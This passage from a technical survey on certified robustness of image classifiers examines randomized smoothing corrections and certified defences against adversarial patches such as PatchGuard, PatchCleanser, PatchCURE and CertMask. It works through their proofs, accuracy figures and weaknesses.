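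In their simplest counterexample, the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19 around a point, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found real label changes within the radii claimed for a filter that other researchers had released.

The remedy is to count each label's votes as a share of all the copies drawn, including the discarded ones, and use the full formula with *p*_A and *p*_B. If "dog" has 9% and the only other label has 1%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.25, compared with the unjustified 0.64 from dog's 90% share of the kept copies. This needs no extra runs of the model. The ordinary formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex set of images. For some other filters, a more complex bound certifies more images than the corrected count.

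### Faster certificates

Several groups have tried to avoid the thousands of network runs. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trained a second network to predict the result of the vote. This network overestimated the radius on about a fifth of the test images, typically by around 30%, so its output is an estimate and not a certificate. *RRISE* calibrates such predictions on separate images so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

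Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the network runs on noisy images. They approximate the network by a linear function near the original image, calculate how noise would spread through it, and convert the result into a distribution over label probabilities. They then draw their samples from this distribution. This made certification nearly ten times faster on standard hardware and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

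They describe the resulting radii as formal guarantees, but the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the approximate distribution, not the error of the approximation itself. The approximation assumes that the noise is small, but on a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 14. Unless someone also bounds the approximation error, the true vote share could be lower than the calculated one, which would make the radius too large.

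### Certificates that hold on average

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their method, ProxC, runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then sets a confidence threshold for a faster test that uses a single noisy copy. The threshold is the lowest one at which images that failed the full certificate rarely pass the test, with an allowance for what an attacker could change. Once the model is in use, only the faster test runs.

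On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, full smoothing with 2,000 network runs per image certified 70.1% of the predictions and reached 56.1% certified accuracy. ProxC approved 56.1% of the predictions, and 48.5% of all images were both approved and correctly labelled. It used 51 runs per image, 50 to find the label and one to test it. The gap was wider at radius 0.5, where ProxC approved 29.0% of the predictions and full smoothing certified 54.7%. The best Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues has 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14, with a deterministic proof and a single run.

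ProxC can also pass every image it rejects to the full certificate. This approved 72.4% of the predictions but was only 2.4 times faster than smoothing alone. The approval rate is higher than the 70.1% for full smoothing because it includes some predictions that the full certificate wouldn't support.

The ProxC guarantee limits how often the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed. In these experiments the limit was 5% of all images, averaged over the images the system receives, the choice of calibration images and the random noise. This gives up several things that an ordinary certificate provides:

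- An approval proves nothing about the particular image. The prediction may be one of the permitted errors.
- The errors may be concentrated in one class or one type of scene, where the rate can exceed 5%.
- An unlucky set of calibration images can also push the rate above 5%. In one experiment it was 5.8%.
- The limit applies to all images, not to the approved ones. If the test approves 56% of images, up to one approval in 11 could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

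The measured error rate at radius 0.14 was lower, at 2.3% of images. But the guarantee also assumes that the unattacked images come from the same population as the calibration set, which may not be true if an attacker can choose the scene. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

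## Patch certificates from counting votes

A patch certificate can come from a vote in which a network classifies many small pieces of the image separately and the label with the most votes wins. A patch overlaps only a limited number of pieces, so it can change only that many votes. If the winning label's lead is too large for those votes to overturn, no patch can change the result. As with certificates based on random noise, the proof requires no analysis of the network.

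### Votes from scattered pixels

Levine and Feizi's 2019 defence against scattered changes, randomized ablation, picks *k* pixels at random, hides the rest, and has a base classifier label what is left. It repeats this for many random selections and outputs the most common label. So that the network can distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, it receives six numbers per pixel: the red, green and blue values, and one minus each of them. These add up to 3 for any visible pixel, so setting all six to zero marks a pixel as hidden.

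If an attacker changes ρ of the image's *d* pixels, the chance that a random selection includes at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

Every other selection is the same in the original and the attacked image, so the base classifier gives it the same label. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most Δ, and a label with a share above ½ + Δ keeps its majority.

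For the dog photograph with 1,000 visible pixels, Δ is about 0.275 if the attacker changes 16 pixels, so "dog" needs more than 77.5% of the vote. A 32 by 32 patch changes 1,024 pixels, and only about one selection in a billion avoids them all. Δ is then practically 1, so no share of the vote is large enough for randomized ablation to certify the photograph against the patch.

### Votes from columns

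Levine and Feizi's 2020 method, derandomized smoothing, relies on the pixels in a patch being next to each other. Its base classifier labels the image from one vertical column at a time, with everything else hidden. The dog photograph has 224 such columns, one starting at each horizontal pixel position, and columns that extend past the right edge wrap around to the left. A column 19 pixels wide contains 4,256 pixels, over four times as many as the random selections above, yet most columns don't overlap the patch.

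Suppose a 32-pixel patch covers pixels 100 to 131 from left to right. A 19-pixel column touches it if the column starts anywhere from pixel 82 to pixel 131, which is 50 positions. In general, a patch of width *m* touches at most

$$\Delta = m + s - 1 = 32 + 19 - 1 = 50$$

columns of width *s*. In the worst case, all 50 had voted for the winner and the attacker moves them to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore safe.

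| Votes for "dog" and "cat" | Lead | After the worst attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 54 | 116 | 120 to 104 | yes |
| 162 to 62 | 100 | 112 to 112 | only if ties go to "dog" |
| 150 to 74 | 76 | 100 to 124 | no |

The defence counts every column, so the certificate is exact and has no failure probability. On CIFAR-10 this takes 32 network runs per image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomized ablation. Counting every column also raised certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch to 57.4%, from 50.4% when the vote was estimated from random columns.

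Levine and Feizi also let a column vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, so it can vote for several labels or none. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many columns of a handwritten digit are completely black and would otherwise cast a meaningless vote. On CIFAR-10, where every column contains some information, the gain was less than one percentage point.

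Square blocks can replace the columns. A block with as many pixels as a column 19 pixels wide would touch the patch in about 18% of positions instead of 22%. But the dog photograph has 50,176 block positions, and each requires a network run. Columns also gave better certificates in Levine and Feizi's tests, clearly better on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the base classifier labelled columns much more accurately than blocks of similar area.

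Metzen and Yatsura (2021) showed in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that column voting depends heavily on the shape of the patch. They tested rectangular patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10. With columns four pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 columns, and certified accuracy fell almost to zero. An attacker has no reason to prefer squares, so Metzen and Yatsura don't consider column voting a general defence against patches.

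### Networks with small receptive fields

Running a network hundreds of times per image is slow. A convolutional network computes a grid of local scores in a single run and averages them, so those scores could serve as the votes. But in an ordinary ResNet-50, each local score depends on a region 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so a patch can affect nearly all the scores. *PatchGuard* reports that a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions on ImageNet from 59.9% to 84.4%, and that the final label was wrong on 99.9% of the patched images.

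BagNet is a ResNet in which filters one pixel wide replace many of the usual three-pixel filters. In one version, each local score depends on a region only 17 pixels wide. For the dog photograph, this version computes a grid of 26 by 26 scores for each label, spaced 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{32 + 17 - 1}{8} \right\rceil = 6$$

positions in each direction, or 36 of the 676.

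Adding up these scores is still insecure, because a single local score has no upper limit. If "dog" leads "cat" by 2,000 points over the whole grid, an attacker can change the prediction to "cat" by adding 2,001 points to the "cat" score at one position. The patches in the *PatchGuard* experiments exploited this by producing extremely large local scores for the wrong label.

One repair is to limit each score. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) replaces every local score *u* with tanh(0.05*u* − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. At each affected position, the attacker can at worst push "dog" down to −1 and "cat" up to 1. With 36 affected positions, "dog" is safe if its total score over the remaining 640 positions leads by more than 72.

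*PatchGuard* instead deletes the suspicious scores. For each label, the defence sets negative scores to zero, removes the 6 by 6 window with the highest total and adds up the rest. Suppose the "cat" scores add up to *t* outside the patch and *e* inside it. If the defence removes the patch's window, *t* is left. If it removes a different window, that window had a total of at least *e*, so no more than *t* is left. The attacker therefore can't raise the "cat" total above *t*, however large the scores inside the patch are.

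The attacker can also set the "dog" scores inside the patch to zero, and the defence will then remove the best remaining "dog" window. The image is certified if the remaining "dog" score still exceeds *t* for every rival label and every patch position. Removing a window barely reduces accuracy on clean images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, removing 6 by 6 windows lowered BagNet's average accuracy from 95.9% to 95.8%.

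Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, reduces each local score to a vote of 0 or 1. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so during training they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. This lets them train the network directly for a large lead in votes, whereas clipped BagNet and derandomized smoothing add their certificates to networks trained in the ordinary way on images or columns.

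### Counting votes by position

The rule that a lead must exceed 2Δ assumes that every vote the patch can reach went to the winner. Metzen and Yatsura instead check the actual votes at each patch position. In the 150 to 74 example, if *v* of the 50 columns touching the patch voted for "dog" and the others for "cat", the attacker can gain only those *v* votes. That leaves 150 − *v* for "dog" and 74 + *v* for "cat", so "dog" still wins if *v* is at most 37. If the "dog" votes are spread evenly across the photograph, any 50 neighbouring columns contain about 33 or 34 of them, and the image that failed the simple rule would get a certificate.

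On ImageNet, this change raised BagCert's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% against a 2% patch, using the same network and no extra runs. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds, while derandomized smoothing with blocks took 788 seconds. BagCert also certified at least 40% of the images against 24-pixel rectangles of every shape tested, including the wide strips that defeat column voting.

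### Vision transformers as voters

Column voting improved considerably when researchers replaced convolutional networks with vision transformers, which can drop the tokens for hidden parts of the image. For a 19-pixel column of the dog photograph, a transformer processes at most 42 of the 196 tokens.

Salman and colleagues compared transformers with ResNets of similar size and left the voting rule unchanged. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a small transformer raised certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 32-pixel patch from 18.3% to 31.6%, and clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5%. Replacing a larger ResNet with a larger transformer raised certified accuracy from 28.1% to 38.3%. Salman and colleagues also got better results from ResNets by stopping training earlier, which accounts for some of the progress since Levine and Feizi's original 14.0%.

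Later methods trained the transformer to cope with missing parts of the image. *ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct images from a few visible tokens. It then votes with columns and applies the same 2Δ rule. *ViP* reports certified accuracy on ImageNet about 2 points higher than that of Salman and colleagues across patch sizes.

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the reconstruction task harder in stages. The network first rebuilds the whole image from 60% of it, then a 60% band from a 30% band, and finally a 30% band from a single column. At each stage it also learns to classify the image. The trained network reached 41.7% certified accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe this as nearly double the previous best result, PatchGuard's 26.0%, but it is only 3.4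 points above Salman and colleagues' transformer.

### The loss of clean accuracy

These methods have to classify an image from pieces that each show little of it. A column 19 pixels wide contains 8.5% of the dog photograph and may show none of the dog. The table gives ImageNet results for attacks that use a square patch covering about 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
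|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomized smoothing, original | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Salman and colleagues, 19-pixel columns | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Salman and colleagues, 37-pixel columns | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 37-pixel columns | 78.6% | 41.7% |

The original derandomized smoothing paper used a 42-pixel patch on images 299 pixels wide, which covers almost the same share of the image as a 32-pixel patch on one with the usual width of 224 pixels.

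An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%. BagNet has 56.5% without a defence, and PatchGuard's masking lowers this by about two points. Most of PatchGuard's drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from the small receptive field. A larger field makes each local score more accurate but lets the patch affect more of them. On ImageNette, PatchGuard had 91.8% clean and 82.8% certified accuracy with a 9-pixel field, and 95.0% and 86.7% with a 17-pixel field. With a 33-pixel field, clean accuracy rose to 96.3%, but certified accuracy fell to 86.0%.

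Column width involves a similar trade-off. A 32-pixel patch touches up to 68 columns if they are 37 pixels wide, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes instead of 100. Yet Salman and colleagues gained almost 4 points of clean accuracy with the wider columns and lost almost no certified accuracy, presumably because more of the votes were correct. On CIFAR-10, they found a much steeper trade-off.

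The best transformers now lose little clean accuracy under derandomized smoothing, though *Filtered-ViT* (2025) still lists reduced clean accuracy and slow inference as common drawbacks of the method. Chen and colleagues' clean accuracy is about 3 points below the 81.8% of an undefended transformer of similar size. The larger problem is the 37-point gap between their clean and certified accuracy. On the images in that gap, the correct label gets the most votes, but its lead is too small for a certificate. PatchCleanser, which hides a small part of the image at a time instead of most of it, has a certified accuracy of 62.1%.

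### Combining three votes

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines three votes, based on rows, columns and blocks. Each vote produces one label, and the majority label is the final prediction. The simplest certificate requires at least two of the three votes to be individually robust, but it does not use the fact that a patch can be in only one place at a time.

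Suppose a patch in the top left corner could overturn the column vote, one in the bottom right could overturn the row vote, and one in the centre could overturn the block vote. None of the three votes is robust alone, but "dog" always keeps its majority if no single patch position lets the attacker overturn two of them. For every patch position, the majority-invariant analysis lists the labels that each vote could produce and forms every combination. It issues a certificate if "dog" wins in every combination at every position.

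On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, the method had 88.1% clean and 57.8% certified accuracy. Column voting with PatchGuard's masking had 84.5% and 57.2% in the same experiment. The paper describes the average gain in certified accuracy over derandomized smoothing as 11 times PatchGuard's, but PatchGuard's average gain was only 0.1 points. The improvement in clean accuracy is larger, but it requires three networks instead of one.

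### Certificates for the top *k* labels

Some applications show several likely labels, such as a shopping app that suggests products matching a photograph. A top-*k* certificate guarantees that no patch can remove the right label from the top *k*, which is easier to prove than a guarantee for the first label. With a patch covering 1% of each ImageNet image, PatchGuard certified 32.3% of the images for the first label and 54.8% for the top five.

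PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet compare the right label with each rival separately. For each patch position, they count the rivals that could catch up if given all the votes the attacker controls, and issue a certificate if the count is below *k*. This overestimates the attacker, who can't give the same vote to several labels.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* illustrates the problem with 17 votes: 9 for "panda", 4 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". A patch touches three of the "panda" votes, which leaves "panda" with 6. Either "cat" or "dog" could rise to 7, so the older method concludes that "panda" might fall to third place. But the attacker would need four votes to bring both up to 6 and has only three, so "panda" stays in the top two.

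The paper's method, CostCert, calculates the fewest votes an attacker would need to push the correct label off the list by bringing enough other labels level with it. If the attacker controls fewer votes than that at every patch position, the image is certified. CostCert does this without searching through all the ways of dividing the votes.

The difference is largest for big patches. A 96-pixel patch touches up to 114 of the 224 columns if each is 19 pixels wide. Even if the other 110 all vote "dog", the attacker can give "cat" 114 votes and win, so no certificate for the first label is possible. Pushing "dog" out of the top two would take at least 110 votes for each of two rivals, or 220 in total, which is more than the attacker's 114. The older comparison still counts all 999 rival labels as threats, because each could receive 114 votes. In the paper's ImageNet experiments with 96-pixel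 patches, CostCert certified up to 57.3% of the images, depending on *k*, while PatchGuard certified none.

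## Patch certificates from masking the image

PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, covers a small part of the image with a blank square (a mask), runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other places. At least one mask covers the attacker's whole patch, so the classifier's input then contains nothing the attacker has changed. The defence alters only the input, so it works with any image classifier.

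### A mask set that hides every patch

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so every position it could take needs a mask that hides it completely. A set of masks with this property is a covering mask set. PatchCleanser uses masks larger than the patch, so that a few dozen are enough for all 37,249 patch positions. For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* masks along each axis, the step *s* and the mask width *m* are

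$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

For the dog photograph, with a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the step is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 pixels and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the picture.

The mask that starts at pixel 33 covers pixels 33 to 96, so it hides any 32-pixel patch that starts between pixels 33 and 65. A patch that starts at pixel 66 would extend one pixel past this mask, but the next mask also starts at pixel 66 and hides it.

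Six positions across and six down give 36 masks. Each hides 4,096 pixels, or 8.2% of the photograph. For about 95% of the patch positions, only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch.

### Two rounds of masks

A single round of masking can reveal an attack but can't determine what the picture shows. Suppose 35 masked copies of a photograph are labeled "cat" and one is labeled "dog". The photograph may show a dog, with a patch that only one mask hides, or a cat, with a patch that has changed one prediction to "dog". The 36 labels are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them can be right in both.

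PatchCleanser therefore adds a second round when the first 36 labels disagree. It finds the most common label and takes each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. The algorithm can end in three ways:

- Case I: all 36 labels in the first round agree, and the defence returns that label.
- Case II: a disagreeing mask keeps its label under all 36 second masks, and the defence returns that label.
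- Case III: no disagreeing mask passes this test, and the defence returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on the dog photograph produces 33 votes for "cat", two for "fox" and one for "dog". The two masks that give "fox" leave at least part of the patch visible. One of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the defence discards "fox". The mask that gives "dog" already hides the patch, so the second masks only cover more of the untouched photograph. If the label stays "dog" under all 36 second masks, the defence returns "dog", even though "dog" had only one vote in the first round.

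### Why no patch can change the answer

The certificate requires the network to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness. The order of the masks doesn't matter, so the number of distinct pairs is

$$\binom{36}{2} + 36 = 630 + 36 = 666.$$

The theorem states that if all 666 predictions are correct, PatchCleanser returns the right label for every image in *A*(*x*).

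To prove it, let the attacker place any patch anywhere on the dog photograph, and let *M* be a mask that hides the patch. With *M* applied, the attacked and clean photographs are identical. Every prediction that involves *M* is therefore the same for both, and two-mask correctness guarantees that it is "dog". We can now check the three cases.

- In Case I, all 36 labels agree. One of them comes from *M* and is "dog", so they are all "dog".
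- In Case II, a disagreeing mask has the same label under every second mask. *M* is one of those second masks and gives "dog", so the label is "dog".
- Case III could go wrong only if the most common label were wrong. *M* would then be a disagreeing mask, and all its second-round labels would be "dog". The defence would already have returned "dog" under Case II.

The proof doesn't depend on the content of the patch or the design of the network. To certify a photograph, which must be clean, a researcher runs the network on 666 masked copies of it, without building an attack. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch on a certified photograph fools the undefended network, the patched version will fail the same test.

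An image that fails the test may still be safe, but a single wrong prediction among the 666 can be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose the network labels a dog "wolf" when *M* and one other mask are both in place. The attacker puts the patch where only *M* covers it and changes the other first-round labels to "cat". In the second round, the labels for *M* include "wolf", so the defence discards "dog" and returns "cat".

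Such a patch may be hard to find. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues measured 77.2% accuracy for the defended transformer under an attack that tried one patch position, and 69.9% under a longer attack that tried ten. Certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. They designed the patches to fool the undefended network, so an attack on the defence itself might close some of the remaining six-point gap.

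### Accuracy and the size of the masks

With these 36 masks, a ResNet has 81.6% clean and 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for the transformer. Clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the undefended networks because occasional mistakes on masked copies rarely change the final label. A wrong label can replace a correct majority only if the network predicts that same label when a disagreeing mask is combined with each of the 36 second masks.

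Certification is much stricter, since one wrong prediction out of 666 loses the certificate. It also becomes harder as the patch grows, because the masks must grow too. The table applies the formulas above to three patch sizes, with 36 masks for each size.

| Patch width | Mask width | Hidden by one mask | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 16.3% | 62.1% |
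| 64 pixels | 90 pixels | 16.1% | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 130 pixels | 33.7% | 64.8% | 20.5% |

In the last row, the network has to recognise the object even when two masks leave only 35% of the photograph visible. It does so for a fifth of the images.

Small objects are hard to certify at any patch size, because two masks may hide them entirely. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy generally rises with object size and varies greatly between classes. Against the 2% patch, the defence certified every test image of a hamster or an African hunting dog, but only 4% of those of a screen or an Appenzeller. The Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed, looks much like several other breeds among the 1,000 classes, so a mask over one distinguishing marking may cause a mistake.

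### The cost in time

The undefended transformer classifies an image in 16.7 milliseconds. PatchCleanser with 36 masks takes 672 milliseconds, about 40 times as long. Since the first round alone runs the network 36 times, this suggests that most clean images need little or no second round.

Using fewer masks makes the defence faster, but each mask has to be larger. Two masks per axis give four in total, each 128 pixels wide and hiding a third of the photograph. The time drops to 79 milliseconds and clean accuracy drops only to 82.7%, but certified accuracy falls to 44.3%.

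These times are for clean images. On an attacked image, each disagreeing mask can add up to 35 new runs, and in the worst case the defence evaluates all 666 pairs. At 16.7 milliseconds each, that would take 11 seconds, so an attacker who can't change the label might still be able to delay it. Certification is also slow. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set.

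In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues give a faster second round, called challenger masking. It takes two masks with different labels, the current candidate and a challenger, and applies both at once. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise the method discards the challenger. This continues until only one label remains.

Each contest eliminates one mask, so the procedure needs at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. The mask *M* that hides the patch is never eliminated, because on a certified image every pair that includes *M* gives the right label. The same 666-pair test therefore certifies images for both versions. But challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy, because it can return a wrong label that would change under some second mask.

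### Training networks to cope with masks

Since the certificate depends on how well the network classifies images under two masks, training it on partly hidden images helps. Xiang and colleagues used Cutout, which blanks out random squares, to hide two 128-pixel-wide squares in every training image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0% for the ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

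Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, looked for more useful training masks. Networks trained with Cutout still misclassified some masked pictures in which the object was clearly recognisable. Ideally, training would cover each image with the pair of masks that causes the largest error, but finding that pair takes 666 network runs per image.

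The Greedy Cutout method first finds the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 36 + 35 = 71 runs. A quicker version finds the worst of nine larger masks and then tests only the four smaller masks that together cover that mask's area. Two such rounds take 26 runs.

With 36 masks, the quicker greedy search raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 61.2% to 63.1% against a 2% patch and from 58.1% to 62.3% against a 3% patch. Clean accuracy fell by about one point, to 82.0%. The gain may be larger for the 3% patch because the training masks were sized for it. In a test with a ResNet, nine masks and a 3% patch, the greedy search did almost as well as an exhaustive one. Certified accuracy was 51.2% with the greedy search and 51.6% when Saha and colleagues searched every pair of masks, compared with 45.1% after training on random pairs.

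Mask training matters even more when a small detail determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reports only 4.8% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet. With a smaller network, a mask near the border made about 3% of predictions wrong, while each of the four central masks made 50% to 59% wrong. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs with this smaller network, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same once a mask hides the digits.

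They then trained the networks with random pairs of the defence's masks, favouring those near the centre. The ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while its clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The paper calls the 4.8% model the original PatchCleanser, but the original uses Cutout by default, and this model had no mask training. Judging by the house-number results, ordinary Cutout might have produced much of the 55-point gain.

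### Masking the features instead of the pixels

PatchCleanser runs the whole network on every masked copy, although the copies are mostly identical. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this repetition by splitting the network in two. The first part processes the unmasked image once. The defence then applies its masks to the resulting features and runs only the second part for each mask.

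This fails with an ordinary transformer because its first self-attention layer can spread the patch's effect to every token, and only a mask covering the whole image would then remove it. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part of the network so that each token attends only to tokens in its own small group. One version divides the 14 by 14 grid of tokens into seven vertical strips, each two tokens (32 pixels) wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two strips, so a mask that covers both removes its effect. The double-masking proof then applies to features as it did to pixels.

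The defence repeats less computation when the split comes later. The table gives ImageNet results for a 2% patch and a transformer with 12 attention layers.

| Defence | Layers run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, strips two tokens wide | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, strips two tokens wide | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
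| PatchCURE, strips two tokens wide | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, strips one token wide | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, blocks of 2 by 2 tokens | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fastest version runs almost as quickly as the undefended transformer and certifies 44.2% of the images, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard, the best earlier defence at a similar speed. It loses about five points of clean accuracy and, according to the PatchCURE experiments, is more sensitive to larger patches.

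Moving the split towards the input makes the defence much slower but adds less than four points of certified accuracy. The shape of the groups matters more. Each mask has to hide at least two sevenths of the features when the groups are wide strips, but the masks can be much smaller with blocks of 2 by 2 tokens, because a 32-pixel patch touches at most four of the 49 blocks.

Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCURE performs best at every speed, but they count PatchCleanser as a special case of it. Splitting the network doesn't always help, since PatchCleanser's faster setting certifies more images than PatchCURE with narrow strips and also runs faster. In these results, splitting helps mainly when users need to process about 20 images per second or more.

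### CertMask and its missing proof

Lyu and colleagues report that their defence, CertMask, needs only one round of masks. For a patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNet, they report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, which would be 13 points above PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

CertMask places its masks so that a chosen number *k* of them hide the patch wherever it is. In the main experiments, *k* is 6. The defence classifies each masked copy of the image once. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they differ but one label appears exactly *k* times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

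This works if the patch changes every prediction except the *k* from masks that hide it, because the right label then has exactly *k* votes. But an attacker doesn't have to change all the others. If six of 24 masks hide a patch on the dog photograph, the attacker can influence the other 18 predictions.

| Predictions changed to "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Votes for "cat" | CertMask returns |
|---|---|---|---|
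| 18 | 6 | 18 | "dog", which has exactly six votes |
| 17 | 7 | 17 | "cat", the most common label |
| 7 | 17 | 7 | "dog", the most common label |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | "cat", which has exactly six votes |

In the last row, the attacker changes only a third of the predictions within reach and "dog" leads by 18 votes to six, but the stated rule still returns "cat". Getting exactly six wrong votes might be difficult in practice. The second row is a more realistic danger, because it only requires that the attack fail to change the prediction under one mask. A mask that hides all but a thin strip of the patch may well leave the prediction at "dog". The right label then has more than six votes, so the rule falls back on the majority, which the attacker controls.

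The proofs in the paper's appendix don't address this problem. They establish when a mask contains a patch, the minimum number of masks needed to hide every possible patch *k* times, and how close one of the layouts comes to that minimum. These geometric results guarantee *k* correct votes on an image that the network labels correctly with any one mask applied, but no theorem shows that the voting rule then returns the right label. The paper also doesn't describe the certification procedure used to compute its percentages.

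Counting the votes differently wouldn't solve the problem. If the model predicts "dog" under the masks that hide one position and "cat" under those that hide another, the picture could be a dog with a patch in the first position or a cat with a patch in the second. PatchCleanser needs its second round to distinguish these cases.

CertMask's 75.5% may simply be the share of clean images that the network labels correctly under every mask. That condition is enough for certified detection, and the PatchCURE paper lists two detection defences with similar figures, 74.3% and 74.6%. This reading also fits the certified accuracies that Lyu and colleagues report against a 3% patch, which are 78.6% when *k* is 1 and 74.0% when *k* is 6. A larger *k* requires more masks, so the network has more chances to make a mistake. But the voting rule offers little protection when *k* is 1, because an attacker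 who changes one label gives "cat" exactly one vote, and the rule then returns "cat".

The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of network runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But CertMask uses many more masks. For the 2% patch, the masks are 48 pixels wide, and the paper's formula with *k* = 3 × 2 gives

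$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks. That is more runs than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666, and the paper reports no running times. Challenger masking already needs at most 71 runs, and it comes with a proof.

CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1% unless someone proves that no patch can produce the vote counts in the second and fourth rows. Lyu and colleagues could instead add a second round of masking and use PatchCleanser's proof, but with 1,176 masks they would have to check 692,076 pairs for each image.

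## Certificates for images that may already be attacked

The certified accuracies reported so far are measured on clean test images with known labels. A model in use receives images without labels, and any of them may already contain a patch. Even if 62% of clean test images have certificates, the user can't tell whether the clean version of a given image would have one.

### Certifying the image that arrives

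Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, showed that a recovery certificate can also work at run time. Call the received image *x̂* and its unknown clean original *x*. The defence runs its certification test on *x̂*, to prove that the label stays the same whatever patch anyone adds to it. If *x̂* already contains a patch, putting the original pixels back would be a change of exactly this kind. The clean original is therefore one of the images that the proof covers:

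$$D(x') = D(\hat{x}) \;\text{ for every } x' \in A(\hat{x}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(\hat{x}) = D(x).$$

The defence doesn't have to find the patch or reconstruct the original.

The argument assumes that every received image is either clean or contains one patch within the budget. If the attacker uses a larger patch, the original may lie outside *A*(*x̂*). An attacker could even replace the whole dog photograph with a picture of a cat. The model might then correctly prove that no patch within the budget changes the answer "cat" and certify it, but this would not guarantee the model's answer for the original dog photograph.

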